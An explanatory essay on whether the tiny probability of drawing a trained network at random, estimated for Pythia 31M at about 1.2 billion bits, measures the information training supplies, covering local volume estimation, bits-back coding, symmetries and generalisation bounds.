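# Does the improbability of finding a trained model by random weight search show how much information training carries?

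## The inference and the ideas it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Random weight search, or guess-and-check, draws complete sets of weights at random until one set passes a test. For a network of any useful size, a single draw almost never passes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance of drawing one small trained language model at about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. Yet ordinary training routinely produces such models. This contrast suggests that training must have supplied the information that blind guessing lacks, and that the logarithm of the improbability gives the amount. Researchers disagree about whether this inference holds, partly because they mean different things by "information" and picture training differently.

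### Training and guessing

A network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Its weights determine which output each input produces. Before training, a program draws the weights at random from a simple probability distribution, usually a bell curve or a uniform distribution. This step is called initialisation, and the distribution is called the starting distribution, or the prior in Bayesian terms.

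Training uses a score called the loss, which is high when the network's outputs fit the training data badly and low when they fit well. Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, write as a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This contribution is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

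Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, that tells how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Each step moves all the weights a short way downhill:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η ∇L(w(k))

Here w(k) is the vector of weights after k steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size. In practice, the program estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

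*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) describes random weight search as an algorithm that draws networks independently from the starting distribution, checks each one against the training set, and returns the first that makes no errors. Because the draws are independent, the millionth is as likely to succeed as the first. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. Gradient descent, by contrast, uses feedback from losses and gradients throughout training.

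Researchers have used random weight search on small problems. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) applies it to standard control tasks and notes that its success depends on the network's architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used it to find classifiers that fit up to 32 training examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) say in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the computation required grows so quickly with more examples or categories that much larger runs are infeasible.

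### Surprisal in a ten-weight network

The surprisal of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. Getting heads on one flip of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and getting ten heads in a row has 10 bits.

Suppose a toy network has 10 weights, each either −1 or +1, and the starting distribution makes all 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings equally likely. Suppose also that 4 of these settings pass the test, which might be to label every training example correctly. A random draw then passes with probability 4/1,024 = 1/256, so the surprisal of passing is log2(256) = 8 bits.

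Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, give the general formula for this case. If K of N equally likely settings are solutions, the information content is log N − log K. For the toy network, with base-2 logarithms, that is 10 − 2 = 8 bits. Specifying one particular setting takes 10 bits, but specifying only that it is one of the four solutions takes 2 fewer. Counting parameters therefore overstates the information whenever many settings would work equally well.

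Denker and Wittner (1987) pictured the same calculation using a huge number of imaginary copies of a network, each with different, fixed weights. "Learning" consists of discarding the copies that disagree with the training data. They sorted the copies by the function each one computes, and estimated that a yes-or-no training example eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining functions. Each halving is one bit, so going from 1,024 settings to 4 takes eight bits.

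Real networks have too many possible weight settings to list. The smallest network that Pakman and colleagues study has 75,958 binary weights, and so 2^75,958 settings. They use a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of these reach a given accuracy. Most networks have continuous weights, so their settings can't be counted, and K/N is replaced by the probability that the starting distribution gives to a region of weight space.

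### Which networks count as success

The settings that pass the test make up the target region, and the literature uses two very different ones.

Bernstein and Yue measure the set of all weights that fit the training data. For a rough estimate of its size, Peleg and Hein use a function that assigns one of two labels at random. Such a function fits n training examples with probability 1/2^n, which for 32 examples is about 1 in 4.3 billion, or 32 bits. Randomly drawn networks can depart from this estimate. For instance, they may tend to give every input the same label, which makes a small training set with both labels harder to fit.

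The other target region is the set of all weights that behave like one particular trained model. Buzaglo and colleagues require exact agreement with a "teacher" network on essentially every input from the data distribution. That is too strict for a language model, whose outputs are probabilities, so Scherlis and Belrose limit how far a network may differ from the trained one and still count as the same. They measure the difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Their usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. They also count only the neighbourhood around the trained model, meaning the points that can be reached in a straight line from its weights without exceeding the limit. The local volume is the probability of that neighbourhood.

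A random setting of the weights can be far less likely to match a model's behaviour than to fit its training data. Training data constrain a network only on the training inputs, and two networks that agree on those may disagree on every other input. If the model fits the data, every network exactly equivalent to it does too, so the equivalent networks are a subset of those that fit. If equivalence is judged with a tolerance, this is only roughly true, because a near-copy may get a few training examples wrong. Suppose the toy network's four passing settings compute different functions when other inputs are included. Then only one setting matches the trained model, whichever of the four training finds. The probability falls from 1/256 to 1/1,024, and the surprisal rises from 8 bits to 10. The gap can be much larger in a large network, because a few thousand labels do not determine what the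 network does with other inputs.

### Why exact weights prove nothing

The probability of an exact setting of the weights, unlike that of a region, cannot measure the effect of training, because it is the same for trained and untrained weights. Every exact setting of the toy network has probability 1/1,024, including those straight from initialisation. Every setting of the network with 75,958 binary weights has a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 22,866. With continuous weights, any exact vector has probability zero and infinite surprisal.

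Yudkowsky (2008) discusses the same problem in a more general setting in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The essay measures how strongly a process steers towards preferred outcomes by the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that random selection would do at least as well. Any particular random-looking string of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so we need a way to tell whether some mind wanted exactly the string that came up. Yudkowsky's answer is that a claim about what the mind wants must make the whole description of events shorter, which a "target" that merely copies out the result does not do.

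This is why the argument needs a region specified by behaviour. Fitting the training data is a cleaner specification than behaving like a particular trained model, because the data exist before training starts, whereas someone chooses the model after training has finished. An untrained network also has a neighbourhood of networks that behave like it, and that neighbourhood has its own surprisal, so the figure for a trained model means little until it is compared with the figure for an untrained one. Scherlis and Belrose make such comparisons across training and find that local volume tends to shrink as training goes on.

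### The inference, step by step

No single source states the inference whole. The version below is a reconstruction, with the point at which each step could fail.

1. Under the starting distribution, the target region has a tiny probability p. The value of p depends on the starting distribution, the choice of region and the tolerance, and for a large network it is an estimate. *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post, raises a related worry. It considers a solution that would take a million random tries to match, which makes 19.9 bits, and asks what exactly a million random tries would be.

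2. Training reached the target region. Anyone can check this by running the trained network, but training may favour an unusual part of the region. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, review models in which typical solutions are isolated from one another, while the solutions that algorithms reach belong to rare clusters. In such a case p mostly describes networks that training does not produce.

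3. So training supplied about log2(1/p) bits. Here p belongs to blind guessing, and training is a different process. In Peleg and Hein's experiments SGD reached zero training error from almost every initialisation, so relative to SGD the surprisal of success was close to zero. Anyone who accepts the step also has to say whether the bits came from the data, from the design of the algorithm or from the computation.

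4. So the trained weights hold about that much information. This assumes that whatever training supplied is still in the weights, and that surprisal and stored information are the same quantity.

When the test for the toy network is whether it fits the data, the inference goes from p = 1/256 to 8 bits supplied, and from there to 8 bits held.

### Four meanings of "information"

An event's surprisal depends on the probability distribution assumed. Drawing a passing setting of the toy network has a surprisal of 8 bits, but this would change if the weights came from a lopsided distribution.

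Description length is the number of bits needed to send an object to a receiver under an agreed code. Sending the toy network's weights one by one takes 10 bits. If the sender and receiver have agreed to leave the last two weights at +1 and have numbered the 256 possible settings of the first eight, they need only 8 bits, provided that a passing setting is on their list. Achille and colleagues stress that the choice of code is arbitrary, and compare it to the choice of a unit. They also point out that a weight carries no information about the task if changing it does not change the loss, so a sensible code uses few bits for such weights.

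Mutual information is how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the training data X and the trained weights W is H(X) − H(X|W), where the entropy H(X) is the average surprisal of the data and H(X|W) is the average surprisal that remains once the weights are known. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Mutual information can be zero even when surprisal is not. For example, a "training" program that ignores its data and always returns the same passing setting of the toy network produces weights with zero mutual information with the data, though the surprisal of passing is still 8 bits.

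Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. The definition doesn't use a probability distribution over objects, and no procedure can compute the quantity in general. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that it can differ greatly from Shannon's probabilistic measure. For example, a source that always sends one of the same two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but both messages can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity.

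One link between surprisal and Kolmogorov complexity matters for the fourth step. Bernstein and Yue observe that a program can specify a network found by guess-and-check using only the seed of a random number generator and the number of draws. The search takes about 1/p draws on average, so with probability above 99.9% the number of draws fits into log2(1/p) + 10 bits. Given a good enough generator, this sets an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of typical networks in the target region, but no lower bound. A network that gradient descent finds need not be typical.

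### Three positions

One view equates the information with the improbability. Bernstein and Yue define information content this way, and Scherlis and Belrose offer it as an interpretation of local volume. Another view accepts this if training resembles Bayesian updating, that is, if it selects low-loss networks roughly in proportion to their probability under the starting distribution. Critics hold that we learn little from the improbability because nobody searches at random. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly complained that the proposed measure mostly reflects the size of the problem space.

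## How the probability of drawing a trained model is estimated

No feasible number of random draws would contain a trained language model, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained one and estimate the volume of the surrounding region of weights that behave similarly. They refine a method from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), which compared the volumes around solutions that generalize well and solutions that generalize poorly.

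### From one model to a region

The trained model's weights, written w*, serve as the anchor. Scherlis and Belrose count an altered network as part of the neighbourhood if its KL divergence from the anchor, averaged over inputs not used for training, is within the tolerance. Huang and colleagues instead used the training loss and counted nearby weights with a loss below 0.1. Divergence from the anchor needs no correct labels and is always zero at the anchor itself, so it also works for a model that is only half trained.

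The program then picks a direction u in weight space uniformly at random and uses binary search to find the radius r(u), which is how far it can move the weights in that direction before the divergence reaches the tolerance. If the network at a trial distance is still within the tolerance, the program tries a larger distance next, and otherwise a smaller one. Each trial halves the remaining interval. The program repeats this search for perhaps a hundred or a thousand directions.

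To turn radii into a volume, picture the region as a bundle of thin cones that meet at the anchor. In n dimensions, the volume of each cone grows as the nth power of its length, which gives

volume = (A/n) × average of r(u)^n

where n is the number of weights and A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. In two dimensions A is the circumference 2π, so a disc of radius r has volume (2π/2) × r² = πr², as it should. The formula is exact if the average runs over all directions. In practice it runs over the sampled ones.

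Ordinary volume has a drawback here, which is that it can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels were never used in their held-out images of handwritten digits. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the measured outputs, so the region extends forever in those directions. They therefore weight each point by the starting distribution. If ρ is the density of a Gaussian (bell-curve) starting distribution, the formula becomes

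local volume = A × average over u of ∫ ρ(w* + t·u) t^(n−1) dt, with t running from 0 to r(u)

Here t is the distance from the anchor. The factor t^(n−1) appears because a cone gets wider farther out, and ρ reduces the contribution of weights that initialisation would rarely produce. The result is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 even if some of the radii are infinite.

### Why the naive estimate is too small

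Raising each radius to the nth power greatly magnifies small differences between radii. In Pythia 31M, the language model in the study, which has roughly 30 million weights, a radius 1% longer than another contributes about 10^131,800 times as much to the volume. The largest radius in the sample therefore determines almost the entire average. Scherlis and Belrose saw this even in a network with a few thousand weights.

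But random directions almost never line up with the longest ones. In a pancake, for example, most directions from the centre leave through the top or bottom after a short distance, and only the few nearly parallel to the plate reach the rim. A few thousand random directions will include some of those in three dimensions, but not in millions of dimensions.

An ellipsoid shows how large the error can get. Its volume is proportional to the product of its half-axes, so it depends on their geometric mean. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has a small component along nearly every axis, so the short axes mostly determine the distance to the boundary. For a typical radius r, 1/r² is about the average of 1/a² over all the half-axes a. Suppose that half of them have length 1 and the other half length 10. The geometric mean is 3.16, but the typical radius is only 1.41. In a million dimensions,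 an estimate based on the typical radius is about 350,000 orders of magnitude too small.

*Hessian and Basin volume*, a forum post that predates the study, makes the same criticism in terms of curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the main axes of the basin around a solution. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the volume depends on the determinant, which is the product of these curvatures. Random directions mostly reveal their average, which is proportional to the trace. The post suggests using the determinant directly, but a single flat direction makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite, so the post adds a constant to every curvature.

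More sampling doesn't solve the problem, because the average of r^n is correct in expectation only if it includes extremely rare directions with enormous values, and a realistic sample contains none of them. The estimate is therefore almost always too low. Scherlis and Belrose use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative random quantity can greatly exceed its mean, to show that the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude thus has at most a 1 in 10^100 chance, and even that error would be negligible in a number with hundreds of millions of zeros. This makes the naive estimate a very safe lower bound on the local volume, and its logarithm gives an upper bound on the surprisal.

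### Aiming at the flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error with importance sampling, which draws the important cases more often than chance would and then corrects for the oversampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, that stretches it towards directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly. They measure the radius along the stretched direction v = Pu and divide that sample's contribution by the length of v to the nth power. Since P has determinant 1, this correction leaves the average unchanged. If the region were an ellipsoid centred on the anchor, the ideal P would turn it into a sphere, and a single direction would give the exact volume.

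For a small network, the program can compute P from the Hessian. Large networks have too many weights for that, but the popular optimiser Adam already collects similar information. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which is larger for weights that affect the loss more strongly. Scherlis and Belrose use these averages as a rough guide to which directions are flat.

Because large overestimates are so unlikely, whichever preconditioner gives the larger volume is closer to the truth. In the digit classifier, the Adam averages did about as well as the diagonal of the Hessian, and both did much better than sampling without a preconditioner. The full Hessian, which should in theory be the best guide, was hardly better than no preconditioner. This surprised Scherlis and Belrose, who suspect that the flattest directions at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the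 longest directions of the whole region.

### Three networks and 1.2 billion bits

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to three networks. The first is a classifier with 4,810 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They tested it on 773 held-out images. The second is a version of the image network ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, which sorts the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. They tested it on 1,024 images. The third is Pythia 31M, a small language model made by their research group, EleutherAI. For this model, they used 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They drew 100 directions per estimate, except when comparing sampling methods.

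For Pythia 31M at a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). Multiplying the exponent by log2(10), about 3.32, gives a surprisal of about 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes.

EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M*, the model's download page, lists 30,494,720 weights, so the surprisal of 1.2 billion bits comes to about 39 bits per weight. *pythia-31m (fp32)*, a copy of the model with its configuration, stores each weight as a 32-bit number, so all of them fit into 976 million bits. The 1.2 billion bits therefore can't be the length of the shortest description of the model, because copying out the weights takes fewer bits.

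The excess probably has two causes. First, the starting distribution gives very low probability to weights that training has moved far from zero. A single weight ten standard deviations out adds about 72 bits more than a weight at zero. Second, even the improved estimate of the volume is probably too low.

A rough count suggests that the second reason could matter a lot. Pythia 31M has a separate list of 256 weights for each of the 50,304 entries in its input vocabulary. The test passages contain 10,926 tokens, so they use at most that many lists. The remaining lists hold at least 10 million weights, a third of the model, and these have no effect on the measured divergence. They could take any values, so they should add nothing to the surprisal of the region as Scherlis and Belrose define it. But a random direction changes all the weights together, and it ends where changes to the other weights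 bring the divergence to the tolerance. The estimate therefore adds surprisal for the free weights, except as far as the Adam averages correct for this.

The small test set also has the opposite effect of lowering the true surprisal, because a network might match Pythia on 20 passages and differ from it on other text. If it had to match on all English text, the neglected lists of weights would matter again, the region would be smaller, and the true surprisal would be higher. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true local volume.

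### Local volume during training

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures, if the errors are similar for the networks being compared. EleutherAI saved copies of its Pythia models throughout training, from the untrained network to step 143,000. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the local volume of Pythia 31M at a series of these checkpoints. The volume drops quickly at first, then declines smoothly and roughly exponentially. The estimates with and without the Adam averages follow parallel paths, which is some evidence that the trend isn't a product of one sampling method. The ConvNeXt network's volume also falls during training.

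A falling volume means a rising surprisal, as one would expect if the network is learning. The volume can keep falling after the network has stopped improving on its training data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, but the volume shrank steadily and accuracy on new problems rose sharply. They defined volume by training loss and estimated it with the older method, which uses random directions and no preconditioner, so only the trend can be compared with the Pythia figures.

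### The poisoned network

Scherlis and Belrose also compared networks that fit the same training data but differ in how well they handle new examples. To make one that generalises badly, they followed Huang and colleagues and "poisoned" the loss:

loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and β sets the strength of the poison. The first part rewards correct answers on the training examples, as usual, and the second rewards wrong answers on a separate set. A large enough network can do both. Huang and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers. Their normal and poisoned networks both labelled every training image correctly, but the normal one got 97.1% of new images right and the poisoned one only 28.2%. They estimated that the regions around good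 solutions to this task were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

In the ConvNeXt experiment, the poisoned network also ended with the smaller local volume, with or without the preconditioner. For much of training it had the larger volume, apparently because the poison slowed its learning on all the data. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the validation set and on the poison set diverged sharply. Fan and colleagues later found smaller volumes for poisoned networks on CIFAR-10 and on the MNIST handwritten digits, with a minor exception at low doses of poison on CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make a noticeable difference.

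Fan and colleagues also found small volumes in networks that generalise well. They compared digit classifiers trained on 60 examples with others trained on 60,000, and measured all of them by their loss on the same 60 examples. The classifiers trained on more data had smaller volumes and were far better at recognising new digits. A plausible explanation for both results is that a network has a smaller volume when it has had to satisfy more constraints, whether these are correct labels or deliberately wrong ones. Wrong labels seem to constrain a network more, since a small amount of poisoned data shrank the volume more than the same amount of correct data did.

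### Copies elsewhere in weight space

The local volume covers only the anchor's neighbourhood, so it leaves out the many distant settings of the weights that compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, defines a symmetry in the strictest sense as a transformation of the weights that keeps the output the same for every input.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to reorder the hidden units. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If two units in the same layer swap places and keep all their incoming and outgoing weights, each unit in the next layer receives the same sum as before. A layer with 512 hidden units has 512 × 511 × ... × 1 orderings, which is about 2^3875. For a network with three such layers, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth,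 Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number of equivalent versions as 10^3498.

Counting every reordered copy of the trained model barely changes the surprisal. The usual starting distributions treat all the units in a layer alike, so every copy has the same local volume. Including all the orderings of a 512-unit layer multiplies the probability by at most 2^3875, which lowers the surprisal by at most 3,875 bits. Pythia 31M has 1,024 hidden units in each of its six layers, which makes about 2^52,600 orderings in total. Counting all of them would lower its surprisal of 1.2 billion bits by about 52,600 bits, or about 0.004%.

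Like reordering, rescaling can produce an equivalent network. In networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) writes out both symmetries layer by layer. Rescaling moves the weights along a curve, so a search along straight lines may cover only part of the curve. This exact rescaling doesn't work for Pythia, which uses GELU instead of ReLU.

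Apart from the symmetries that researchers can write down, quite different weights might give nearly the same outputs by other means. There would have to be enough of these solutions to multiply the probability by 2^12,000,000 just to lower Pythia's surprisal by 1%. That isn't impossible in a space with 30 million dimensions, and Fan and colleagues make the related point that many small regions can together outweigh a few large ones.

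Ainsworth and colleagues found some evidence that the solutions SGD finds are less scattered than this might suggest. They trained pairs of networks separately, reordered the hidden units of one to match the other, and then moved gradually from one set of weights to the other. In several cases the loss barely rose along the way, which suggests that both networks were in the same low-loss region. But they also constructed a case in which no reordering connects two good solutions this way, so the pattern seems to depend on how SGD searches. A random draw could land on solutions that SGD would never reach. Pakman and colleagues count solutions for binary networks across the whole weight space, so they include distant copies, but they judge solutions by accuracy rather than by resemblance to one model.

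The local volume is therefore a lower bound on the probability of drawing any network that behaves like the trained one on the test inputs. The estimate of the local volume is also almost certainly too low. For both reasons, the figure of 1.2 billion bits overstates the surprisal.

### What Scherlis and Belrose conclude

Scherlis and Belrose present local volume as a measure of complexity, with less probable networks being more complex. They also see it as a way to test the volume hypothesis, the idea that gradient descent finds networks that generalise mainly because these fill most of the low-loss region. They call their results broadly consistent with a weak form of this hypothesis but say that any specific version needs more research. They hope local volume will help predict how well a network generalises. More speculatively, they suggest measuring it on a narrow set of inputs, such as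 mathematics problems, to learn how difficult those problems are for a model.

The first attempt to extend the measure, EleutherAI's follow-up post on inductive bias, had mixed results. It applied the measure to small networks with different depths, weight scales and activation functions. Other researchers had found that random networks with larger weights and more layers compute more complex functions, so such networks should have had smaller local volumes, but they did not. Volume generally fell when the networks learned modular addition, as it had for Pythia. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks made the late jump from memorising the examples to solving new ones.

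## The view that the improbability is the information content

Knowing p exactly would not settle whether log2(1/p) should be called "information". Those who think it should can point out that it is the length of a message from which someone else could obtain a working network. It also puts an upper limit on how many training examples a random search needs before the network it finds does well on new inputs.

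### Ruling out networks with examples

The idea goes back to work at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Denker and Wittner (1987) used their imaginary collection of fixed networks to work out how much data a network needs. Each input is a string of N bits with a yes-or-no answer, so there are 2^N possible inputs and 2^(2^N) possible functions. Each example removes at most half of the remaining functions on average. An architecture that can compute every function therefore needs all 2^N examples to single one out, which leaves no new inputs to generalise to.

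Suppose an architecture can compute only 2^S0 functions. Denker and Wittner call S0 its initial entropy. In the most efficient case, about S0 examples are enough to single out one function. For example, a 10-bit input has 1,024 possible values. If S0 is 50, then 50 examples could be enough to determine the outputs for the other 974. A more versatile network has a higher S0 and needs more data.

Denker and Wittner estimated S0 by adding up the bits in all the weights, then making deductions for settings that differ only in the order or sign of the hidden units and for digits of a weight too fine to matter. They reckoned that the useful precision of a weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections into a unit. In a longer paper on the same ideas, *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, Denker, Schwartz and colleagues proposed a measure of the information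 content of a learning task and of how efficiently a network extracts information from the data. They called this the most important part of the paper.

S0 counts functions regardless of their volume in weight space, so a function computed by a quarter of the settings counts the same as one computed by a single setting. In the toy network with 1,024 settings, drawing the common function at random has a surprisal of 2 bits, while drawing the rare one has a surprisal of 10 bits. Later work took these shares of weight space into account. In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) showed that the learning curve, which plots performance on new inputs against the number of examples, depends only on how generalisation ability is distributed across the starting collection of networks, before any learning takes place.

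Suppose that one random network in 1,000 is always right and the rest are right half the time. Each of the others has a 1/1,024 chance of getting ten examples right. About half of the networks that get all ten right are therefore perfect, and one picked at random from this group gets about 75% of new inputs right on average. After 20 examples, 99.9% of the networks that have made no mistakes are perfect. The surprisal of drawing a perfect network is log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, and it takes roughly 10 examples before perfect networks begin to outnumber the others that fit the examples.

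### Naming a network by its place in a list

Bernstein and Yue describe a network by a seed and a number of draws, which can also serve as a message. If a sender and a receiver agree on the starting distribution, the random number generator and the seed, both can produce the same endless list of random networks. The sender then only needs to send the position in the list of the first network that falls in the target region, which takes about log2(1/p) bits, or 8 for the toy network.

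An unlucky search adds only a few bits. The receiver also has to know where the number ends, which standard codes indicate with about 2 × log2(log2(1/p)) extra bits. For Pythia 31M, where log2(1/p) is estimated at 1.2 billion bits, this adds only about 60 bits.

This works for any target region with nonzero probability and requires no knowledge of what the weights do. The code length is valid even though nobody could carry out the search for a large network, because the length of a message doesn't depend on how long the sender takes to find it.

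### Getting bits back

The index leads the receiver to whichever suitable network comes up first. Someone who has already trained a network may prefer to describe the neighbourhood of that network instead. Hinton and van Camp showed how to do this with the "bits-back" argument in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004), Honkela and Valpola credit Wallace with introducing this kind of coding in 1990.

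In Hinton and van Camp's setting, a sender and a receiver both know the training inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then sends its weights and the errors it makes on the training set. The receiver runs the network and corrects its errors to recover the outputs exactly. A larger network may make smaller errors, but its weights take more bits to send. Hinton and van Camp wanted to minimise the total number of bits sent, because they expected a network to generalise well when its weights contain much less information than the training outputs do.

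Each further decimal place in a weight makes the message longer, but many weights can vary a good deal without harming the model's performance. Hinton and van Camp therefore trained a bell curve Q for each weight instead of a single value. A wide curve means that the weight can be imprecise. The sender and receiver agree in advance on another bell curve, P, which determines the code.

To send a weight, the sender uses some random bits to pick a precise value w from Q and encodes that value using P. The message is long, but the sender gets a refund. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can run the same learning algorithm as the sender and recover Q. Knowing both Q and w, they can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have been part of some other useful message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the cost:

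net cost = average over Q of log2(Q(w)/P(w))

This net length is the KL divergence between Q and P. Extra decimal places make the original message longer, but they increase the number of bits recovered by the same amount, so the net length stays finite. If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that should be 1, give or take 0.1, takes about 3.3 bits. If it can be off by 0.5, it takes about 1.2 bits. A weight for which Q is the same as P takes no bits.

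For the toy network, bits-back coding gives the same answer as before, 8 bits. Sending an exact setting takes 10 bits, but the sender uses 2 random bits to choose among the four passing settings, and the receiver recovers those 2 bits. The answers agree because when Q is the starting distribution P restricted to a region of probability p, Q(w)/P(w) equals 1/p everywhere in the region, so the net message length is exactly log2(1/p). Bits-back coding therefore turns the local volume of a trained model into the description length of its neighbourhood.

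The receiver must recover the training outputs to get the extra bits back. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, point out that someone who wants only the model may be unable to do this. Their program uses the shared random number generator to draw about 2^D candidates from P, where D is the divergence in bits. It picks one at random, favouring those that are much more probable under Q than under P, and sends that candidate's position. This takes about D bits, without needing to get any back.

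Since the number of draws grows exponentially with D, Havasi and colleagues divided the weights into blocks. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, they allowed 20 bits per block, or about a million draws. After fixing each block, they continued training the remaining weights so that those weights could make up for a poor choice. The compressed classifier took up 3.03 kilobytes instead of 1,720 and had a test error of 0.69%, against 0.7% for the original. They also compressed the image classifier VGG-16 from 60 megabytes to 384 kilobytes, and its error rose from 6.5% to 6.57%.

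The compressed LeNet-5 is about 24,000 bits long, so finding it all at once would take something like 2^24,000 draws. Searching for it block by block takes only about 1.3 billion draws, each of a single block, and the message is about the same length. However, 24,000 bits is not the surprisal of an ordinary LeNet-5 under its usual initialisation, because Havasi and colleagues trained the network to be easy to compress and fitted the spread of P to the task during training.

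### The information content of very wide networks

Bernstein and Yue define information content as the surprisal of fitting the training data, and they calculate it for networks with infinitely many hidden units. They consider Denker and Wittner's approach of counting the ways to reorder hidden units, but the limit this gives on the information keeps growing as the network gets wider, because the number of possible weight settings grows much faster than the number of reorderings.

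The problem is easier at infinite width because each weight matters less as the network widens. In that limit, if the weights are random, the network's outputs on the training inputs follow a joint bell curve, and the architecture and the inputs determine how the outputs are correlated. If a positive output means "yes" and a negative one "no", p is the probability that every output has the right sign.

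For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two input vectors at right angles to each other, Bernstein and Yue's formula gives a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, between the two outputs. Both outputs are positive with a probability of about 30%, so two "yes" labels have a surprisal of about 1.7 bits. A "yes" followed by a "no" has a probability of about 20% and a surprisal of 2.3 bits. If the outputs were independent, the surprisal would be 2 bits in both cases. Random networks tend to give both inputs outputs of the same sign, so matching labels take less information to fit.

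The same effect can be huge when there are many training examples. If the outputs were independent, n labels would take n bits. But if the outputs within each class always had the same sign and the two classes always had opposite signs, half of all random networks would fit the data perfectly. The information content would then be 1 bit, however many examples there were.

Bernstein and Yue combine this calculation with a theorem that Valle-Pérez and others proved in 2019. The theorem belongs to PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits the errors of models drawn from a distribution:

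average test error ≤ (I + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Here I is the information content in nats, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance of getting a training set for which the bound fails. The average is over all the networks that fit the data, weighted by the starting distribution. If fitting the labels takes n bits, the bound on the error is at least 0.69, which is useless because guessing is wrong only half the time. If it takes far fewer bits than there are labels, nearly all the networks that fit must also do well on new inputs.

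To test the bound, Bernstein and Yue trained networks of finite width on three tasks with handwritten digits: telling 0s from 1s, telling even digits from odd ones, and learning random labels. They estimated the information content from 10,000 random samples. The bound was well above the actual error rates, but on the two real tasks it was below the error rate of guessing and fell as the number of examples grew. It was lower for the easier of these tasks. For the random labels, it was above the error rate of guessing, as it should be.

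These results support the view that the improbability measures something real about learning, because it can be used to distinguish a learnable task from a meaningless one. But the theorem is about the average over all solutions, so it applies to trained networks only if training finds fairly typical ones, as Bernstein and Yue acknowledge.

### How many examples guess-and-check needs

For guess-and-check itself, no such assumption is necessary. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a bound for a single network found in this way. Let p now be the probability that a random network computes exactly the right function. The network will have an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples exceeds

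(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

If p is 2^−1000, the acceptable error is 0.1 and the acceptable chance of failure, δ, is 0.01, then ln(1/p) is about 693 and 3 ln(2/δ) is about 16. Dividing their sum by 0.1 gives about 7,090 examples. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with a billion weights needs no more examples than one with a thousand if p is the same.

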